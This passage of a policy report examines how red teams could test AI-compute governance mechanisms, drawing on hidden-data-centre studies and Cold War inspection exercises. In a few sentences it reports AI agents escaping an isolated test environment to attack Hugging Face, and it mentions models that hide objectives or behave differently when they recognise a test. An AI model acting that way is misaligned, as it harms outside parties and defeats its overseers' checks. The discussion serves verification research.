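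Under the June text, the Commerce Department must answer some of the questions a red team would ask. It must assess how susceptible the possible mechanisms are to tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. But the first of these assessments is due two years after enactment, a year after the department has to impose the requirement. The text doesn't require a field trial or an attempt by outsiders to break a mechanism, so officials could base the whole assessment on desk research.

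Some of the bill's limits would also help an evader. The department can't use the bill to require physical changes to chips for location checks, so weaknesses in how current chips store their keys would remain. The bill would allow a fingerprinting program because that is only software. It also exempts chips in the United States, so another country could not use it to check on American developers.

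The public argument has mostly been about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. A few days before the bill passed the last step required for inclusion in the defence package, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own software, which can report where chips are. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. "Untested" is still a fair objection, because software that correctly locates an honest customer's chips may fail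 when a customer tries to fool it.

### Finding a hidden data centre

If an evader's chips aren't in any tracking system, the verifier has to find the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide treaty enforcement into three problems: tracking new chips, preventing misuse of monitored chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations need less and less computation, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

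The table below summarises their account of how a facility's appearance changes with its size. The last column adds how long H100s running at peak speed would take to reach the imaginary treaty's limit.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Buildings with similar equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size | 28 hours |
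| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nearly half of US commercial buildings | 4 months |

Satellites are good at finding the largest facilities in the table. A facility of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a cooling tower is unusual on a building that small: just 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW.

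Satellites aren't good enough to enforce the imaginary treaty, because a facility with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and could break the limit in four months, or most of a year at a more realistic speed. They would be far more useful for enforcing the two proposals on Koopmanschap and Barten's list that ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Even 10,000 H100s running at peak speed would need more than three years to reach that threshold.

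The verifier's rights also affect what it can find. It can use satellites without permission. Aircraft take more detailed pictures, but a state can close its airspace. Electricity records require the power company's cooperation and won't show an evader that generates its own power. They also include many innocent customers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much power as the smallest facility in the table. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from an underground site hidden from cameras, but someone must first suspect the site and place a sensor nearby.

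A verifier can learn more by combining several kinds of access than from each alone, since a building that looks like a warehouse may still use far too much electricity for one. But all these estimates assume the owner isn't trying to hide the facility. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier can't rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 for reliable detection comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

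### How many chips are missing?

A verifier can also count chips to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unidentified Chinese owners and the rest to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten say investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

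Koopmanschap and Barten don't show how they get from 4.5 million untraced chips to one million. To reach one million, investigators would have to trace about 78 per cent of the remaining chips, the same share that Epoch managed the first time, though these are presumably harder to trace. Elsewhere they say that the number of chips with no known owner could be from hundreds of thousands to millions. Until someone does that tracing, a cautious verifier should use 4.5 million.

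The units are also a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents but give these totals in chips, without converting between them. If the totals are already in H100-equivalents, the estimate needs no conversion. If they refer to individual chips, a million might equal only 315,000 H100-equivalents if all were older A100s, or well over a million if all were newer than the H100.

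More fundamentally, knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips (15 per cent) to particular facilities, although it looked only for large facilities. A well-known company could keep some of its chips in a secret building, or a government could order it to. So 4.5 million is an upper limit only if every identified owner is honest. The imaginary treaty would need a much tighter limit anyway, because a million H100s running at peak speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 minutes.

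### A data centre on the seabed

A red team can also use a desk study to decide whether an unusual way of hiding chips deserves more attention. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea.

Existing underwater data centres are much smaller than the secret facility would be. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using up to 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. The secret facility would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much power as Natick, and 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Teague and colleagues think power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry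 much larger loads and the sea is cold.

An undersea data center would be hard to build in secret, because a verifier would have only a short list of shipyards and ships to watch. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure vessels, and they build them in a small number of large shipyards that satellites can watch. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay power cables of the right size. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot those that stop broadcasting.

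Once the pods were running, the verifier would have much less to go on. Teague and colleagues estimate how much their waste heat would warm the sea using

ΔT = P/(c × v × w × h),

where ΔT is the rise in temperature, P is the heat released each second, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster and h is the depth of water that the heat mixes into. In calm water, a 150-megawatt cluster could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite might detect. In a current of 0.17 metres a second, even a densely packed 200-megawatt cluster would warm it by only 0.3°C, which is no more than natural variation. Most coastal currents are faster than that.

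Sound would travel farther. The pods' electrical equipment would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone could probably detect it from 5 to 20 km away. Territorial waters extend about 22 km from the coast, so the verifier would need permission or a covert mission. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so the verifier would probably also need an underwater drone to inspect the source with sonar. A treaty could provide for such surveys, and a state that refused them would attract suspicion.

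Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the biggest obstacle to running chips under the sea. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, 100,000 chips would suffer about two interruptions an hour. Technicians on land can often fix these by cleaning or reconnecting a cable. Under the sea, the state would have to raise a pod or install a huge number of spare parts in advance.

On this argument, the need for maintenance would both hamper the project and expose it, because the verifier would notice ships visiting the site. A state could reduce both problems by paying for enough spare parts. It could also lay the cables before the treaty came into force, or disguise the work as a commercial project. The Chinese company Highlander already operates underwater data centres off Hainan, so unusual marine work there might have an innocent explanation.

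Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be much easier to use than an underwater site, because lorries and staff could come and go without attracting attention and technicians could reach the machines. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that contractors on an underwater project would be witnesses to it. But they calculated the chances of detection only for the underwater site, and they accept that a site on land might be easier to find once it was running. A red team would have to study the mine and the industrial building in the same detail before it could rank the three options with much confidence.

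### What alleged smugglers have done

The best-known recent case of suspected smuggling involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that was a major customer of Nvidia. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. According to Infobae, Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The listing is not a court verdict, and it doesn't establish how many chips, if any, reached China.

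If the allegations are true, the evader bought its chips openly and diverted them afterwards. A count like Epoch's could have recorded those chips as traced to a known owner, and a satellite search for secret buildings in Southeast Asia would have found nothing wrong. The paper studies concentrate on how an evader would hide a data centre, but this evader would have started by becoming a trusted customer. A red team should include that step in its list of routes and consider a chip seller's commercial interest in believing its customers.

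Location checks would suit such a case better, because chips that moved to China would respond too slowly or stop responding. Some Chinese companies instead rent computing power from data centres abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Location checks would not detect this, because the chips stay where their owner said they would be. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule in November 2026 to restrict the practice.

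The known cases can't show how common smuggling is. Nvidia says the authorities and the press have found only an insignificant amount, but the amount found is only a minimum. The smugglers who are discovered may also be unusually careless, so the known cases may make evaders look less capable than they are.

Paper studies work best on questions that physics or arithmetic can settle. They can show, without a field trial, that an evader can't send a signal faster than light, or that a 1 per cent change in a 2.9-second calculation could hide a move to another country. Field trials are needed to find out how people and equipment behave, such as how often compliant owners' chips fail to respond, whether an auditor notices a substituted machine, or how long a satellite analyst takes to become suspicious of a warehouse.

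Some of these trials would be fairly cheap. A cloud company could move a few dozen registered chips to another country and leave decoys behind, without telling the people who run the location checks. A government could put a megawatt of computers in an industrial estate and ask analysts to find them, first with satellite images alone and then with electricity records. A seabed trial would cost far more and can probably wait until someone has run the one on land.

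## What have field exercises with real evaders found?

Arms-control officials have sent inspectors into working sites whose staff were trying to deceive them, which none of the AI exercises described so far did. In 1967 the United States had its own officers inspect the dismantling of nuclear weapons while plant staff tried to cheat them. The test measured how often the inspectors caught the cheating and how many secrets they saw. About twenty years later, Britain began to admit practice inspectors to some highly secret military sites. These exercises mostly tested the host, who had to show that a site was innocent without revealing what went on there.

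### Forty real weapons and thirty-two fakes

In 1965 the US government proposed that it and the Soviet Union each destroy some nuclear weapons and put the uranium to peaceful use. The United States would give up 60,000 kg and the Soviet Union 40,000 kg. Each side would want proof that the other was destroying real weapons, but neither wanted to reveal how its own weapons worked. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how a unit called Project Cloud Gap rehearsed the inspections for such a deal in Field Test FT-34.

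From June to October 1967, 26 inspectors followed 40 weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes through four nuclear plants. All but one were serving officers, and all had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They had ten days of training and worked in teams of two or four. The real and fake weapons came in four identical batches. Inspectors could examine the weapons before disassembly and the materials afterward, but they could not watch the disassembly itself.

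The evaders could cheat by handing over less uranium or plutonium than they claimed, or by taking it from something other than a weapon. Plant staff did the cheating under the direction of a separate control team and were not allowed to harass the inspectors. The inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the plants, watched every inspection and listed the secrets it exposed.

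The organisers tested four levels of access. Each level in the table includes everything in the one above it, and the last column counts secrets exposed at all four plants.

| What inspectors could do with a weapon | Fakes caught | Real weapons called fake | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at, measure and weigh the outside | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| Look through access doors, use a Geiger counter | 40% | 10% | 41 |
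| Take photographs, identify radioactive materials | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| Study X-rays | 62% | 5% | 112 |

At the lowest level, the inspectors judged 48 per cent of the weapons correctly. Calling every weapon real would have been correct for 56 per cent. About one in seven of their accusations was correct, compared with about nine in ten when they had X-rays.

These detection rates depend heavily on which fakes the organisers chose to build. They designed one type for inspectors to expose at the second level of access, one at the third and one at the fourth. The last type, a converted warhead from a Hawk anti-aircraft missile, was meant to pass at every level. If the designs had worked as planned, inspectors would have caught none of the fakes at the first level and 25, 50 and 75 per cent at the next three, which is fairly close to the actual figures. A state that could make something as good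 as the Hawk fake would have no reason to use the other three types, so 62 per cent probably overestimates how often inspectors with X-rays would catch a real evader.

Increasing team size helped less than improving access. Teams of four caught 45 per cent of fakes, compared with 34 per cent for teams of two, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered the difference unimportant. Even with X-rays, no team identified all 18 weapons in a batch correctly.

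After the field work, five teams of engineers and physicists from the weapons laboratories judged the same designs on paper, using the information available at each level of access. They were about as accurate at telling real weapons from fakes as the inspectors in the field, at 67 per cent compared with 66. They wrongly called only 2 per cent of real weapons fake, compared with 9 per cent in the field, but they also caught fewer of the fakes, 28 per cent compared with 40. The experts seem to have wanted stronger evidence before calling a weapon fake.

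Atomic Energy Commission staff had doubted from the beginning that the field test would be worth the trouble. In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written soon after the field work ended, they said it had given them no reason to change their minds. They also pointed out that the government had already decided it didn't matter whether the weapons were real, provided each side handed over the agreed uranium and plutonium. On that view, a fake weapon with real uranium inside was harmless. But inspectors then had to measure the uranium, and they were much worse at this than at recognising weapons.

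### Seven out of 187

Inspectors checked the purity and composition of the recovered metal in the plants' own laboratories. In the main exercise and two extra rounds at Oak Ridge, staff rigged 187 of 504 steps in the analysis by adjusting the instruments or substituting materials. The inspectors caught seven of these, or about 4 per cent.

| Exercise | Rigged steps | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, main exercise | 48 | 3 |
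| Uranium, main exercise | 32 | 0 |
| Uranium, extra round, first group of officers | 47 | 3 |
| Uranium, extra round, second group of officers | 48 | 1 |
| Uranium, extra round, professional scientists | 12 | 0 |

The scientists worked for the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, so they knew this kind of laboratory well. They detected none of the 12 attempts, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a team with a true detection rate of 22 per cent would still miss all 12 about one time in 20. The officers' results support the same conclusion. Their training in chemistry made no measurable difference, and it mattered little whether they did the analysis themselves or watched a technician do it, because skill does not help when the host has prepared the instrument to give a wrong answer.

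The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency described the 4 per cent detection rate as a substantial risk for the evader. This could be true of an evader that had to cheat many times. If each attempt independently had a 4 per cent chance of being detected, inspectors would more likely than not detect at least one of 20 attempts. However, the detections in FT-34 were not independent. All three detections by the first group in the extra round came from a single team, after one rigged instrument malfunctioned. The second group's only detection came from a technician who mentioned a change to the equipment in front of the inspectors without realising what it meant. The organisers repaired the instrument and briefed the technicians, and neither problem happened again. A state that rehearsed its cheating might make very few mistakes.

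Most of the uranium cheating in the test involved exaggerating the amount by about 2 per cent. Specialists who reviewed the results thought a determined host could reach 5 per cent before skilled inspectors would probably notice. Under the American proposal, an exaggeration of 5 per cent would have let the United States keep almost three tonnes of the 60 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium it had promised to give up.

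The inspectors also compared the weight of each batch of weapons with the weight of the materials that came out, to check that nothing had gone missing. For one batch, three teams found differences of less than 12 pounds, while the fourth found a difference of 800 pounds. That difference was about 3 per cent of the batch's total weight, but it equalled 93 per cent of the weight of the batch's uranium and plutonium. The causes included poor scales, losses during smelting and arithmetic mistakes. Errors like these could have concealed a large theft even if the evader had falsified nothing.

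### What the inspectors saw by accident

The organisers did not try to hide secrets, because they wanted to find out how many an inspection of an ordinary weapons plant would reveal. The total of 112 at the highest level of access counts some secrets more than once, because inspectors could learn them in more than one way. Without these repeats, the specialists counted 60 secrets at the highest level and 33 at the lowest.

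Many of the leaks came from things nobody had considered secret. Empty shipping containers were unclassified, but inspectors could work out the size of a weapon part from its container's shape. They could also deduce the frequency of a weapon's radar by measuring its antenna. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and laboratory analysis of it revealed another secret.

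The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that a purpose-built facility, with standard tools and covers over sensitive features, could cut the number of exposed secrets to one at the lowest level of access, three at the second and five at the third. X-rays would still expose 59. Nobody built such a facility for the test, so these figures are the organisers' predictions.

A panel of anonymous experts also scored how valuable the information would be to a foreign government. They gave the lowest level of access an average of 9 points, the second 18, the third 27 and X-rays 97. Full access to the disassembly, which the field test did not include, scored 445. By this measure, the second level seems to improve detection a lot while revealing little more. It raised the share of fakes caught from 3 to 40 per cent and the score by about 10 points. X-rays raised detection by only another 9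 percentage points and the score by 70 points.

But AEC staff, whose specialists had watched the inspections, thought that even a Geiger counter had revealed extremely sensitive information, particularly about thermonuclear weapons. People working for the same government thus disagreed about how much sensitive information a single measurement revealed, and rival states negotiating an inspection treaty would probably disagree even more.

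Full access might not have settled every doubt either. In the paper exercise, all the teams identified every weapon correctly when given full access, but some teams were only 99 per cent sure that the weapons would explode with their full force. AEC staff thought that only detonating the weapons would make this certain, but they did not recommend doing so.

### Practice inspections in Britain

In the 1980s, governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention considered allowing challenge inspections, which any member could demand anywhere in another member's territory. But a bunker suspected of holding nerve gas might really hold nuclear weapons, and its owner would want to prove there was no nerve gas without disclosing the nuclear weapons.

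Britain's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office completed six practice challenge inspections at British sites in two years, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1990). They wanted to find out whether a host could demonstrate compliance and still protect national security. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) gives a technical adviser's account of what went wrong at first.

In the early exercises, the hosts revealed as little as they could, and inspectors had to argue for each piece of access. Sometimes they won a long argument over a building and found it empty. This made them more suspicious, so they demanded more access, and the hosts' caution put more of the site at risk.

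The British responded with a procedure they called random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose which 20 per cent of the bunkers to enter. The inspectors waited while staff covered sensitive features, and someone checked that nobody carried anything out. At another site, where Britain designed and made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again let the inspectors choose up to 20 per cent. The team included a nuclear scientist but could not work out what the building was for.

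Cooper argues that the inspectors' free choice effectively ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building, because the hosts could not have known which zones to keep clean. That depends on how many zones the weapons would occupy. If inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones at random, and k zones contain something forbidden, the chance that they enter at least one of those zones is

1 − C(40 − k, 8)/C(40, 8),

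where C(n, r) is again the number of ways to choose r things out of n. With one forbidden zone, the chance is only 20 per cent. With five it is 69 per cent, and with ten it is 92 per cent. Random selective access is therefore good at finding a large stockpile and poor at finding a single locked room. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, an evader would need to expect a penalty more than four times as large as its gain before it did better to comply.

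The published accounts of the British exercises don't include the figures that made FT-34 useful. Cooper mentions no planted chemical weapons and gives no detection rates. The exercises are good evidence that a host can admit inspectors to a secret site and keep most of its secrets, but they can't show that the same inspectors would have caught a host hiding a violation.

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports further lessons from John Walker, a British official. Walker thought the owner of even the most secret building could offer some form of access if the staff had prepared carefully. Hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspicious, because the inspectors felt they were being steered. Walker advised inspectors to concentrate on a few important targets and not to let the use of equipment dominate the inspection.

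### What happened to the designs

FT-34 led to many proposed changes. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a single purpose-built facility, laboratories that the inspectors controlled completely, and another full trial before the United States agreed to admit foreign inspectors. But the Soviet Union had rejected earlier versions of the American offer, so there was no agreed treaty to revise. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, officials concluded from the tests that verifying the destruction of weapons without revealing secrets was difficult and perhaps impossible.

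The British changed the design of their exercises along the way, introducing random selective access because inspectors in the early rounds had been frustrated. The exercises' influence on the treaty is harder to establish. Britain presented a paper on the trials to the negotiators in June 1989 (Hansard, 1989) and a full analysis in July 1990. A list of documents from the Conference on Disarmament (1990) shows that the Soviet Union, both German states, France, the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia also reported trial challenge inspections that year.

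In July 1991, Britain, the United States, Australia and Japan presented a joint proposal on challenge inspections, according to Hansard (1991). The U.S. Army describes this as a move away from inspections "anywhere, any time" and towards managed access, with up to six and a half days to negotiate what inspectors could see. The timing suggests the trials had some effect. But the United States was already worried about military and commercial secrets, and would probably have wanted limits anyway.

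The finished treaty came into force in 1997 and allows inspectors up to 84 hours at a challenged site, unless both sides agree to extend the visit. Britain kept practising. Hansard (1999) records another exercise at a defence site with international inspectors and foreign observers, and UKNI (2012) describes later rehearsals with Norway of managed access for nuclear inspections.

By mid-2002, however, no member had requested a real challenge inspection. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither used the procedure that so many countries had rehearsed. Tucker mentions fears of a retaliatory inspection and the need to protect intelligence sources. The practice inspections could not have revealed this reluctance to request an inspection, because each began after someone had already decided to inspect.

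They also involved teams of only about ten people. In 2002 a workshop of 28 experts discussed an invented case of a much larger inspection, in which 30 inspectors had to visit a chemical complex of about 700 acres. The only two airlines with daily flights to the country had ten seats each, so the team would have needed at least two days to arrive.

### From weapons plants to data centres

The laboratory results from FT-34 carry over most directly to AI. An inspector who reads an instrument prepared by the host is in much the same position as a verifier who receives telemetry from the owner's chips. The 4 per cent detection rate doesn't carry over, since it depended on particular instruments and on staff who made mistakes. But the test shows that expertise is a poor substitute for control of the equipment. This supports plans in which the verifier owns the power probe or repeats the calculations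 on a computer it trusts. It also suggests that a red team should attack the readings before spending much time on disguising the training.

Compute accounting has a problem similar to the one with weighing the bombs. If a year's accounts for a data centre with 10,000 H100s were wrong by 3 per cent, as the worst weight balance in FT-34 was, 2.6 million chip-hours would be unexplained. At peak speed, that is enough for nine training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre can measure chip time more accurately than the weapons plant measured weight, but its records must also account correctly for repairs, idle periods and failed jobs. A field trial could measure the error at an honest site before anyone tried to cheat.

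Random selective access would work very well for detecting some kinds of cheating in a data centre. Suppose a secret training run occupies 50 of 1,000 racks of chips, and the inspectors choose 200 racks at random. The chance that they miss all 50 is less than one in 70,000. The owner could cover the other 800 racks to keep its customers' work private.

This calculation assumes that the racks stay as they are while the inspectors choose which to examine, and that the inspectors can recognise training when they find it. Both assumptions were reasonable for chemical weapons. A host can't easily carry shells out of a bunker past inspectors watching the door, and an inspector with the right instrument can tell a chemical shell from a nuclear one. But a data centre's owner can stop a training job with a single command, and the chips look the same whether they were training a model or answering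 questions. The verifier would therefore need a way to freeze the machines, or a record of past work that the owner couldn't alter, before announcing which racks it wanted to see.

Verifiers would also have less time with AI. The speck of material in FT-34 was still on the floor after staff had cleaned the area, and East Germany submitted a paper in 1990 on using chemical traces in challenge inspections. A verifier who arrives late at a chemical plant may still find something. In six and a half days of negotiations over access, 10,000 H100s running at peak speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP five times, and the owner would still have time to erase the logs. Delay would be much less of a problem for a counting rule, such as a limit on unregistered chips, because the owner would have to move heavy equipment out of the building, which satellites or guards at the gate might detect.

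No one knows how many secrets an AI inspection would expose. Rahman and Tajdari expect telemetry to reveal no trade secrets, but the unclassified containers in FT-34 are a reason to test this. A company could give outside engineers a few months of its own telemetry and ask them to deduce as much as they could about its models, customers and training methods. It could then do the same with photographs of the cables and cooling equipment. The results would show which measurements exposed few secrets, as the panel's scores did for weapons, although companies and governments might again disagree about how much those secrets mattered.

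A trial in a data centre could copy much of the structure of FT-34. The control team would hide training among ordinary work on some racks and run only ordinary work on others. Different inspection teams would get different levels of access, and a separate group would record every secret the inspectors could have learned. The evaders should be free to choose their best disguise and use it repeatedly. FT-34 took about 43 person-years to plan, run and analyse. A trial at one data centre might need considerably fewer, because FT-34 required duplicate staff and equipment at four plants around the country.

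## What can a red team not show?

A red-team exercise can support a claim that a particular route works, that a repair stops that route, or that the team found no route with the time and money it had. None of these claims establishes that no route exists, although officials keen to adopt a mechanism may read "we found nothing" that way.

One example is enough to show that a route works, but showing that no route exists requires covering every possible route, including those nobody has thought of. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, apply this distinction to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents built on an OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment. The tests were accurate for what they covered, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws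 that they had missed.

To support a claim that a repair works, the team has to attack again after the repair. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports such a test on a set of software checks. The researchers planted 17 defects of four kinds, and the checks accepted 14 of them before the repairs and none afterwards. This is good evidence that the repairs work against those 14 defects, but the researchers also describe a backdoor they didn't build, which only a review of the specification would stop. A repair can also leave a related attack possible. In Rahman's simulation, the memory limit blocked large sites full of A100s, but two small sites with H100s could still break the agreement.

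There is an exception when someone can list every route. If a data centre has 12 cables to the outside world, an inspector can check all 12. Kang and Kim point out that the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the real system. A list of cables, for example, leaves out radio signals. A mathematical proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, but the program that checks it may have errors, as AI testing recently found in Lean, a widely used proof checker. The proof may also use the wrong definition of safety or describe a different system from the one in use. For example, a proof that a monitoring device works doesn't cover a technician who connects it to the wrong chip.

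### Thirty failed attempts

Suppose a red team tries to get past a monitor n times, and every attempt fails. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this 5 per cent, which is approximately

3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a success rate could be when every attempt has failed. If 30 attacks fail, the rate could still be up to 10 per cent, and if 300 fail, up to 1 per cent. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that they looked for and didn't find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search was. Thoroughness matters for red teams too, because the formula counts a failed half-hearted attack the same as a failed serious one.

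For deterrence, the rule is not very demanding. With the gain of 3 and loss of 1 used earlier, a verifier must catch more than 75 per cent of violations. Eleven independent attempts, which most red teams could make, would support that with 95 per cent confidence if they all failed, since 0.75¹¹ is about 0.04.

The rule assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones. Suppose that one of 40 ways to disguise training always works and the rest always fail. A red team that picks a method at random for each of 30 attempts has a 47 per cent chance of missing the one that works. It will then report a success rate of no more than 10 per cent. That is correct for an evader who also picks at random, whose true success rate is 2.5 per cent, but an evader who finds the working method will succeed every time.

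A red team that gets through in 20 of 30 attempts hasn't shown that two-thirds of real violations would succeed. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated red team for language models, notes that a search concentrating on weak spots doesn't estimate how common failures are.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises the rule for a different reason. A deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions, so it is better to include whatever is already known. For example, training uses more energy than inference on the same text, which gives a physical reason to expect a power monitor to work. Thirty failed attacks on it are therefore more reassuring than thirty failed attacks on a device that nobody understands. But rival governments may start with different beliefs and draw different conclusions from the same failed attacks.

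### How much a failed attack should change your mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Let q₁ be the chance that a test finds a problem in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it reports one in a safe system. After n independent clean results, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

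Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change these odds within a fixed budget. Kaur applies it mainly to benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts for testing AI models. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at a rate p or at half that rate. If p is 1 per cent, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If p is 0.1 per cent, the same result divides them by only about 1.3. Even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answers can't halve the odds when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

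Those boundaries don't carry over to governance mechanisms. A popular AI model receives prompts from millions of people, so it makes sense to ask how often it fails. A treaty has a few potential evaders who choose their routes deliberately, and an expert may start with a route that random attempts would almost never find. Kaur also shows that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, but with a mechanism, one working route outweighs any number of failed attempts because the evader can choose it.

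The formula for Λ still applies, since it holds for any test with known q₁ and q₀. Kaur's warning about counting attempts also applies, because an expert who makes 100 attempts and learns from each has run one campaign, not 100 independent trials. If that single campaign fails, the exact 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate is 95 per cent. A second trial would require another team to start from scratch.

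Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a test on a system known to have the problem. For a governance mechanism, the organisers could plant weaknesses in a copy and see how often red teams find them. The table shows what failed campaigns would then imply, assuming a 50 per cent chance of a serious weakness beforehand and teams that never report a weakness that isn't there.

| Share of planted weaknesses found | Chance of a weakness after one failed campaign | After three failed campaigns |
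|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 42% |
| 60% | 29% | 6% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |

These figures are probably too optimistic. Designers can only plant weaknesses they have thought of, so the real ones may be harder to find. Three teams that have read the same research may also overlook the same things.

Kaur bases the amount of evidence needed on how bad each mistake would be. If approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the starting odds are even, Λ must be no more than 0.01 to justify approval. Teams that find 60 per cent of planted weaknesses would need six failed campaigns to reach that threshold. The mathematics is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, but q₁ and q₀ are hard to estimate, and few exercises on AI governance have tried to estimate either.

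### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that regulators expect tests of AI models to prove things they can't. They reviewed 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the model access needed to produce the evidence it calls for with the access independent testers normally have. They call the difference the audit gap. They rated three of the 21 red, meaning testers don't have the necessary access at scale, and 16 amber, meaning testers could partly close the gap. They rated California's SB 53 red because it requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, while outsiders can usually see only a model's answers and its documentation.

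Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and the ratings depend partly on their judgement. More importantly, they argue that a test can show that a model has a certain ability, or that it makes few errors under specified conditions. It can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. They call a safety claim fragile if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the claim.

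This part of the argument carries over well. A state that has successfully hidden a data centre leaves the same inspection record as an honest state. Inspectors can count the chips at a site to check a claim that it has 10,000, but they can't check this way that the state has no other sites, which makes that claim similar to the one about hidden objectives. Access matters here too, because a red team that has only read a description of a monitoring device can't vouch for the one the factory delivers.

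The analogy is weaker for the mechanism's own design. Nobody can yet read a large model's parameters well enough to rule out a hidden objective, but a red team can read a treaty, take apart a monitoring device and interview the inspectors. It can therefore sometimes examine every way to get past one part of the mechanism, though it can't do this everywhere else an evader could operate.

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, and inspectors may do the same. People who know an exercise is under way will probably be more alert than they would be in the third year of routine visits. Organisers can reduce this problem by running some tests unannounced.

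Defenders of testing reply that regulators rely largely on tests and structured safety arguments to approve aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products face. On this reasoning, a test of a location check's timing deserves more confidence than a test of whether a state could bribe an inspector.

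### Players who aren't a state

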